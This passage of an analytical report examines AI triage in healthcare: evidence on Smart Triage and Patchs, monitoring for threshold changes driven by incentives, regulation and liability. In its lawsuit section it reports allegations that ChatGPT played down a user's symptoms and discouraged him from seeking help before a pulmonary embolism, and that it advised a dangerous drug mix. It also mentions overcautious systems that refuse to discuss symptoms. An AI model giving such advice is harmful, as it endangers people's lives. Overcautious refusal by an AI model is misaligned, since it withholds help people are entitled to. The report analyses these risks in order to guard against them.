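The evaluation includes one of the partner measures, and the result looks good, with 70% fewer patients needing a repeat appointment. However, the practice also lengthened its appointments from 10 minutes to 15, and 85% of those booked through the new system were face to face. Either change could have reduced repeat visits even if triage did not improve. The evaluation apparently had no comparison practice, so it can't separate these causes. A count of repeat appointments also leaves out patients who went to an emergency department.

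Suwar reports that 73% of patients found the system easier to use than the previous route, but overall satisfaction fell from 93% before the system to 89% afterwards. This small drop may be due to chance.

There is much less evidence on safety than on waiting times. Building Better Healthcare's article claims that a study has proven an autonomous system safe and effective from end to end, but does not say how many emergencies were missed or how many patients were followed up. *Autonomous AI Triage in the NHS*, a blog post from iatroX, which provides a free reference tool for clinicians, says that the evaluation found no safety concerns and that the system correctly escalated urgent cases. It gives no figures either, so "no safety concerns" could mean that someone traced thousands of patients or only that nobody filed a complaint in five months.

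iatroX also suggests that the drop in same-day requests shows less over-triage. That's possible, but a system that moved urgent patients into later appointments would produce exactly the same drop. Only the outcomes of those patients can distinguish the two. The post then looks forward to stronger evidence from a controlled study in 40 practices, but the study it describes appears to be a trial of Patchs, a different product that uses machine learning. A good result for Patchs would say very little about Smart Triage.

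### Patchs in 40 practices

The Patchs trial has a far stronger design. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence triage in online consultations*, Brown, Peek and Kontopantelis (2024) planned to randomise at least 40 English practices that already used the Patchs form. Half would switch on its AI triage and half would carry on without it, with at least 12 months of data before and after. This controlled interrupted time series would test whether the trend changes when the AI is switched on, and whether it changes more than in practices without it.

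Of 122,504 earlier requests, staff had marked 6.5% as urgent or emergency. About a quarter of those were late, meaning staff had not completed an emergency request within 24 hours or an urgent one within 48. Without AI, staff see requests in order of arrival until someone reads and flags them. The AI flags a suspected emergency at once, moves it to the top of the inbox and tells the patient to contact emergency services. If it predicts an urgent problem while the practice is closed, it refers the patient to NHS 111.

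The main outcome is the share of urgent and emergency requests that are late. Patients and clinicians chose it because it matters to them, but practices with and without AI count it differently. Practices without AI count a request as urgent only if staff label it urgent, while those with AI also count requests that the AI labels urgent and staff don't relabel.

Suppose a practice without AI has 100 urgent requests, 25 of them late. A practice with AI has the same 100 requests and the same 25 delays, but the AI also labels 40 routine requests as urgent, 3 of them late, and nobody corrects the labels. The share of requests labelled urgent that are late is then 28 out of 140, or 20%, compared with 25% at the practice without AI. This is the five-point improvement the trial was designed to detect, although no patient has received care any sooner.

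Brown and colleagues should be able to expose this by running the AI silently on requests to the comparison practices and repeating the analysis with the AI's labels in both groups, as they plan to do. But if the AI labels an emergency routine and staff don't notice, neither analysis will count it as urgent, so it can't count as late. Labels that staff leave unchanged also count as correct when the researchers calculate the AI's accuracy. An earlier test in 14 practices put the AI's sensitivity at 94% for urgent and emergency requests combined, but it too used staff decisions as the right answers.

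Patients who cancel their requests raise a similar problem. Some will cancel after the AI tells them to seek emergency care or suggests self-help, and the practice then receives only an entry in a folder separate from its main inbox. The main analysis assumes that these patients found care elsewhere without delay, and a second analysis leaves them out. Neither establishes what happened to them. The researchers plan to examine emergency visits and admissions, but they link those records to practices, not to individual patients. They could see that a practice's patients went to hospital more often, but not whether the extra visits were by people who had cancelled.

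The trial might also miss a real benefit. Its power to detect a five-point improvement is close to 100% if practices hardly differ from one another, 72% if they differ a little, and 21% under the most pessimistic assumption tested. If a practice assigned to the AI declines it or doesn't reply, the main analysis counts it as a comparison practice. Practices that ignore emails may also be slow to answer patients, so counting them this way would make the AI look better. The researchers plan to repeat the analysis with those practices in their original group, and that version deserves at least as much attention.

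The chief investigator, Benjamin Brown, is part-time chief medical officer of the company that developed Patchs and owns shares in it. The study has better safeguards than most supplier-linked studies, including a published protocol, an independent steering committee, co-investigators without a financial interest, and analysts who don't know which group had the AI.

ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024), the trial's entry in a public registry, gives a completion date of 30 April 2026, so the trial should have finished by now, but the entry lists no results. OneAdvanced's *GP Triage*, a sales page for Patchs, advertises responses to urgent requests that are twice as fast and 43% less triage work. It also gives an average time of under an hour "for completed requests", which leaves out patients who are still waiting.

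Another evaluation, by the University of Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe, is due to finish by the end of January 2027. Shaw and colleagues will interview patients and staff, accompany staff at work, review the literature and hold workshops with suppliers and policymakers. They will also draw up a monitoring framework that local services could use to decide whether to adopt, continue or stop using AI triage. The framework should help services agree on what to measure, which most currently have to work out for themselves. But the evaluation is mainly about how services use these systems and how that could improve, so it is unlikely to show buyers how many emergencies a given product misses.

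### When a target, price or threshold changes

Monitoring can also reveal misalignment, especially if someone keeps a dated list of every change to the software, the contract and the prices. The practice may not know about every change, since a supplier can be the one running the software. Rapid Health, for example, is responsible for operating, maintaining and developing Smart Triage (Rapid Health, 2026). A practice using a service like this should require notice of every update that could alter a disposition.

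| What the data show | Possible misalignment | Innocent cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositions become less urgent when a bonus for diverting patients begins | The supplier has raised the threshold to earn the bonus | A wave of winter infections has ended | Run last month's requests through the old and new versions |
| Emergency referrals finish just under a contractual limit every month | Someone adjusts the threshold to stay under it | Demand is steady and the limit is realistic | See whether referrals drop in the last week of each month |
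| The operator's own clinic gets more patients after its fee rises | The system favours the more profitable service | The clinic has added evening appointments | Compare hours when its opening times did not change |
| Hospital visits by people sent home fall after a new target | The system has discouraged people from seeking care | Triage has improved | Ring a random sample, including people who cancelled |

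Running old requests through both versions is the most useful of these checks because it compares them on the same patients. If the new version sends fewer of those patients to hospital, a change in who uses the service can't be the reason. If the system is a chatbot, the tester has to remember that the new version might have asked different questions and received different answers.

A comparison group helps in interpreting changes in outcomes. Suppose that after a bonus begins, the share of turned-away patients who go to an emergency department within three days rises from 1.0% to 1.8%. In similar practices without the bonus, it rises from 1.0% to 1.1% over the same weeks. The increase with the bonus is 0.7 percentage points larger. With 10,000 turned-away patients in each group before and after, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once or twice in 1,000 comparisons.

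Even that result wouldn't establish the motive. Perhaps the practices with the bonus also had a software update that week, or a local walk-in centre closed and its patients began going to hospital. A higher threshold also raises this share by itself, because the extra people it turns away are sicker than those already being turned away. If clinicians approved the new threshold and expected the increase, they made a trade-off that patients can dispute, but the problem is much more serious if nobody outside the sales team knew about the change.

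Better monitoring can cause a false alarm. When a service starts ringing patients back, it will find missed emergencies that it used to overlook, so its recorded miss rate will rise. Managers should compare periods with the same amount of follow-up, and shouldn't penalise a supplier when better follow-up first raises the count.

### How often people make the same mistakes

A system's miss rate is hard to judge without knowing how often staff miss emergencies. The best large measurement comes from emergency departments. Sax and colleagues examined 5.3 million visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California and compared the urgency nurses assigned with the care patients went on to need. By that standard, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%.

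The same study shows how much the denominator matters. Among patients who went on to need treatment to keep them alive, nurses had assigned only 65.9% to one of the two most urgent levels. If a supplier compared its software's under-triage of 10% of emergencies with the nurses' under-triage of 3.3% of all patients, the nurses would look much better than they were. The nurses could also see patients and measure their vital signs, which an app can't.

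Figures for telephone nurses and receptionists are less useful. The nurses who checked the scenarios for Janiszewski and colleagues chose the right disposition 94.4% of the time, but they were judging complete written cases with answers taken from a guideline. For GP practices, the closest figure comes from the earlier Patchs data, in which staff completed a quarter of urgent requests late. This measures delay rather than error, since a receptionist may recognise an emergency but find that no doctor is free. Staff records, like the software's, also leave out emergencies that nobody recognised.

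A service should therefore measure its staff the same way it measures the software. The better way to compare them is to run the software silently on requests that staff are already handling, as the Patchs researchers planned to do in their comparison practices. Comparing the patients that staff and the software each turned away isn't enough, because staff may get the more complicated cases.

This also makes the comparison much less work. If staff and software agree on 9,400 of 10,000 requests, those cases can't show which is better, so the service needs to trace and review only the other 600. If 12 of the 600 turn out to be emergencies that only the software would have sent to hospital, and 3 are emergencies that only staff sent, the software would have missed fewer emergencies than staff did. The service then has to count how many unnecessary visits the software would have added. Emergencies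 that both missed will be among the 9,400, and only linked records and callbacks can find them.

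## What regulators require and who answers for errors

When triage software wrongly sends home someone with a heart attack, the law determines who must report the error, whether the product can stay in use and who compensates the patient. The answers depend largely on how the seller describes the product. A company that sells software "to assess chest pain" has far more legal duties than one that sells much the same software "to manage appointments".

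### European device law and the AI Act

Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, predicting or monitoring disease in individual patients. An app that asks about a tight chest and tells a user how urgently she needs care will usually qualify. The regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that all but the simplest class I devices require an outside assessor, called a notified body. The maker needs clinical evidence and a risk management plan before launch. It must then monitor the product and report serious incidents, within ten days if a patient has died.

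The AI Act adds a second set of rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those used for emergency patient triage (Annex III). Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and demonstrate accuracy. A hospital using such a system must monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell patients about it.

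None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the amended *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by other EU safety laws, including medical devices. Systems already on sale before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply eventually. A vendor that advertises "AI Act compliance" for a triage tool in December 2026 is therefore describing its preparation for these duties.

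The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify software that ranks patients in an emergency department as high-risk, even if it makes no clinical assessment. Another high-risk example is a chatbot that judges urgency in mental health crises. The guidelines place software that schedules medical appointments outside the emergency category.

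The draft is less clear about triage tools that are also medical devices. Osborne Clarke reads it as applying both routes to them in parallel. But one paragraph of the draft seems to make Annex III a fallback for tools that the device route does not cover. Tools that the device route does cover would then have eight more months to comply.

### Britain's safety cases and the review of its rules

British device law also depends on the maker's intended purpose, but it requires less of many products. Even NHS Pathways is in Class 1, the lowest-risk class, where makers generally declare for themselves that they meet the rules. Registration with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is therefore not evidence that anyone outside the company has tested the software.

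Two NHS standards fill part of this gap in England. DCB0129 applies to suppliers of health software, and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. Each supplier and organisation must appoint a clinician as safety officer, list the ways the system could harm patients and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. A practice's own safety case should cover local hazards, such as a patient filling in the form after the last appointment has gone. Buyers should check that the supplier's safety case lists under-triage as a hazard, estimates how often it happens and names whoever accepted that rate.

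The rules may soon change. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission to review the regulation of AI in healthcare, and its call for evidence drew 761 responses. According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards.

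The 73% figure covers one aspect of the framework, and the respondents were volunteers rather than a representative sample. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) reports that 77% of patients and members of the public thought the framework too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents found it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Someone can also believe both that safety standards are weak and that approval takes too long, so the 73% does not show support for stricter rules across the board.

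The responses also showed that some healthcare professionals didn't know that the Yellow Card scheme, which many associate with side effects of medicines, already accepts reports about software that is a medical device. A GP who discovers a missed emergency may therefore never report it.

The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes a system in which new models would start under close supervision and gain wider permission by performing safely. Devices would be monitored continuously, the public could search for safety problems with a particular product, and the MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), from HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, welcomes a further proposal for guidance on how people use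 these products. Such guidance would be valuable for triage, because participants in Bean and colleagues' trial often failed to benefit from a chatbot's correct suggestions. None of these recommendations is law, and the government had not yet responded when the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) appeared.

### The FDA's exemptions and the states' chatbot laws

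In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and the states regulate the practice of medicine. OpenAI's *Keeping patients first* proposes to work within this division.

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from medical device law, but only if it advises health professionals who can check the basis for its advice themselves. Software that advises patients does not qualify. A separate exemption covers general wellness software, which encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. This exemption can cover an app that encourages people to walk more, but not one that advises whether a tight chest needs an ambulance.

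A triage system for patients can easily meet the legal definition of a medical device, but in practice the FDA does not regulate many of these systems as devices. Its 2022 policy on medical software lists products for which it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. One example is a questionnaire about signs and symptoms that recommends the most suitable type of healthcare facility, which describes a front-door system fairly well. A developer whose product fits this example can launch it without showing the agency a sensitivity figure, though the FDA can change the policy without a new law.

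State laws mostly govern what patients are told, and none of the three described here limits how many emergencies a chatbot may miss. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice. California's AB 3030 covers clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. They must display a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. Messages about scheduling are exempt. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires them to label advertisements in a conversation and disclose the business ties behind them.

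### Three systems under the same rules

| System | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot that disclaims medical use | Must tell users it is AI; can avoid device and high-risk duties if it consistently excludes medical use | Probably not a device if its maker intends no medical purpose | Can argue it is not a device; some state laws apply |
| Hospital's front-door chatbot | Usually a device; high-risk duties come later | Usually a device; NHS safety standards apply in England | May be a device that the FDA leaves alone; California requires a disclaimer |
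| Tool that books without review | Escapes most duties if it only schedules; should be a device if it judges urgency | NHS safety standards apply either way in England; a device if it judges urgency | Scheduling is largely unregulated; judging urgency may fall under the FDA's policy |

Makers of general chatbots can avoid regulation most easily, although a single line in the terms of service may not be enough. Under the EU's draft, according to Osborne Clarke, a reasonably foreseeable use counts as intended unless the company excludes it in its documents, advertising and terms. Pew's survey found that people ask chatbots whether to see a doctor, so that use is foreseeable. A company that disclaims diagnosis in its terms but advertises stories of users who recognised a heart attack would be in a weak position. Bogdanovic describes such chatbots as largely unregulated in Britain.

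The hospital has the fewest ways to keep its chatbot outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. If it instructs a general model to sort patients when the model's maker disclaims medical use, it has changed the product's purpose and may take on the developer's duties under the Act. Osborne Clarke adds that one high-risk module can make a combined system high-risk, and that having a clinician check the output doesn't change the classification. A hospital that adds triage to its appointment chatbot could therefore bring the appointment functions under the high-risk rules too.

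The booking tool is the hardest to classify, because "scheduling" can mean two things. The tool is only scheduling if a nurse has decided that the woman must be seen tonight and the software finds the room. But if the software uses her answers to determine that she can wait until Thursday, it is triaging her, even if its supplier calls this scheduling.

A public service's booking tool might also fall under another entry in Annex III, for systems that decide who is eligible for public healthcare. The European Commission treats software that prioritises scarce home-care hours as high-risk, because it affects who gets care and when. Rationing GP appointments looks very similar, although the Commission doesn't list it as an example. A supplier would prefer to compare its product with software that only directs an application to the right office, which the Commission gives as an example of a system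 outside this entry.

Regulation 2026/1744 gives suppliers a further reason to choose their words carefully, because it excludes functions intended solely for service efficiency, automation or convenience from the parts of a product that count as safety components. A supplier may cite this exclusion even though it doesn't exempt a triage tool that is itself a medical device.

A reviewer can determine whether the tool judges urgency by entering two patients with different symptoms and the same free appointments, then checking whether their symptoms change the times it offers.

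### Who pays when a patient is wrongly turned away

In July 2026, Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in the clearest test so far of a chatbot company's liability. According to the complaint, as summarised in eMarketer's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, ChatGPT at first told Winters to see a doctor. In later conversations it dropped that advice, suggested diagnoses and drugs, played down his symptoms and encouraged him to ignore friends and relatives who wanted him to get help, the complaint alleges.

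According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT urged him to stay in his recliner until he had another 8 to 10 episodes. On 13 July 2025, hours after one such exchange, he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. Doctors found clots in both lungs and said his immobility had probably made them worse. He is suing for negligence and the unauthorised practice of medicine. He also wants the court to halt ChatGPT Health, which did not exist when he fell ill.

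OpenAI responded that its terms of service address this limitation and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs a doctor (Quartz, 2026). A spokesperson told MDLinx that ChatGPT should never replace medical care (*Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him*, 2026). OpenAI will find it harder to rely on that disclaimer if the chatbot talked Winters out of seeing a doctor. Winters will have to show that he would otherwise have gone in time, and that going would have spared him some of the harm.

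News reports call this the first case of its kind, but an earlier suit made a closely related claim. In May the family of Samuel Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had recommended mixing Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026). Futurism's *Not a Doctor* reports that the family blames defective design and says the chatbot never encouraged him to get medical help. The defective-design argument may suit triage better than the comparison with an unlicensed doctor, because the court would then examine design choices such as the threshold for escalation.

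Both cases concern software that only advises. When a hospital or practice uses software to control access to care, an English case about a receptionist is probably a better guide. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four to five hours. A triage nurse would have seen him within half an hour, but he left after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage from a bleed. The UK Supreme Court held that the hospital trust had breached its duty not to give patients misleading information about waiting times, although the receptionist had no clinical role. A trust would struggle to argue that it owes patients less care when a chatbot, rather than a receptionist, gives the wrong answer.

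The hospital might then try to recover the money from its supplier. Respondents to the MHRA's call for evidence disagreed about whether the professional, the provider or the manufacturer should be liable. One suggestion was to divide responsibility according to what each party controls, which works reasonably well for triage. The supplier is the obvious party to pay if the woman reported sweating and the software failed to take it into account. The hospital is the obvious party if it had raised the threshold that week to reduce crowding, or had left alerts unread overnight. A nurse who had ten seconds to check each decision could make a good case that the staffing was at fault.

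In each group, between 77% and 88% of respondents thought the current liability law was insufficient or had gaps. But 62% of those from industry said existing laws work in most cases. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, a law firm's commentary, also points to insurance policies that don't mention AI, so a buyer should ask its insurer about coverage before launch.

In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses.

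All of these claims depend on records. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short because a patient in England normally has three years to bring a claim. The buyer's contract should require the supplier to keep the full conversation, the software version and the threshold in force at the time for at least three years.

### What companies must reveal about their objectives

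| Regime | Accuracy and safety | Objectives and thresholds | Commercial ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU device law | Required | Only as part of the safety evidence | Not required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required from the postponed dates | Recorded for regulators | Not required |
| UK device rules and NHS standards | Required | Only where relevant to safety | Not required |
| FDA | Required if it enforces device rules | No general duty to tell patients | Not required |
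| Utah's mental health chatbot law | Limited safety duties | Not required | Advertisements and the ties behind them |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring disclosure of objectives. A high-risk system's technical file must describe what the system is designed to optimise, so a developer that trained its model to predict cost would have to record that. But the file is for regulators, and neither patients nor buyers have a general right to read it. A patient affected by a decision based on an Annex III system can ask for an explanation of the part the system played. The explanation might show that the software rated her as low-risk, but it would not show whether the supplier earns a bonus for every patient diverted.

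Consumer law covers some commercial ties. EU rules forbid companies from hiding payments for a higher place in search results, and this ban might extend to a chatbot that ranks clinics. The rules don't cover a triage tool that sets a high threshold for recommending a visit because its operator is paid to reduce visits.

The British recommendations would let patients search for safety incidents and learn when AI is involved in their care. These changes would improve on the current transparency rules, which 71% of respondents to the call for evidence thought insufficient. But a supplier could comply fully and still keep its diversion targets secret. For now, a buyer who wants to see the threshold, the system prompt and the payment terms has to require their disclosure in the contract.

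### Whether software should owe the patient loyalty

A duty of loyalty would require the operator of a triage system to put patients' interests ahead of its own and its customers'. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed a similar duty for companies that hold personal data. Doctors already work under such rules. In Britain, for example, the General Medical Council forbids them to let their financial interests affect how they refer patients.

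The main argument for the duty is that rules about accuracy can't catch an advertiser or insurer that sways only borderline cases. Disclosure alone doesn't help much either. If the woman with the tight chest reads that an antacid company sponsors the chatbot, she still can't tell how much to discount its advice, and she is in no state to try. It would also be odd if a hospital could escape a rule that binds its doctors by replacing them with software.

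The need to ration care is a serious objection to requiring loyalty to the patient. A system loyal only to one patient would send her to hospital even when her risk was small, and would give her the last appointment ahead of a sicker stranger. No public health service could run that way. Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, raise a different problem with Balkin's proposal. A company's directors also owe duties to its shareholders, so a business that lives on advertising may be unable to be loyal to its users, and calling it a fiduciary could win it trust it doesn't deserve. A vague duty might also frighten developers into building systems that send everyone to hospital or refuse to discuss symptoms, which would do the most harm to people who can't afford a doctor.

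These objections are much weaker against a narrow duty that bars payments, ownership and business targets from changing the clinical disposition than against a broad one. A service could still ration appointments by need under published rules, provided it recorded what each patient needed before checking which appointments were available. Regulators could enforce the duty by submitting the same case twice and changing only the advertiser, the insurer or the clinic's owner. They would also need to see the threshold for escalating care, since these paired tests can't show whether it is too high for everybody.

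The operator would owe this duty to the patient, even when a relative is typing. For a general chatbot, the duty would have to begin when someone asks whether a symptom needs care, even if the company's terms exclude medical use.
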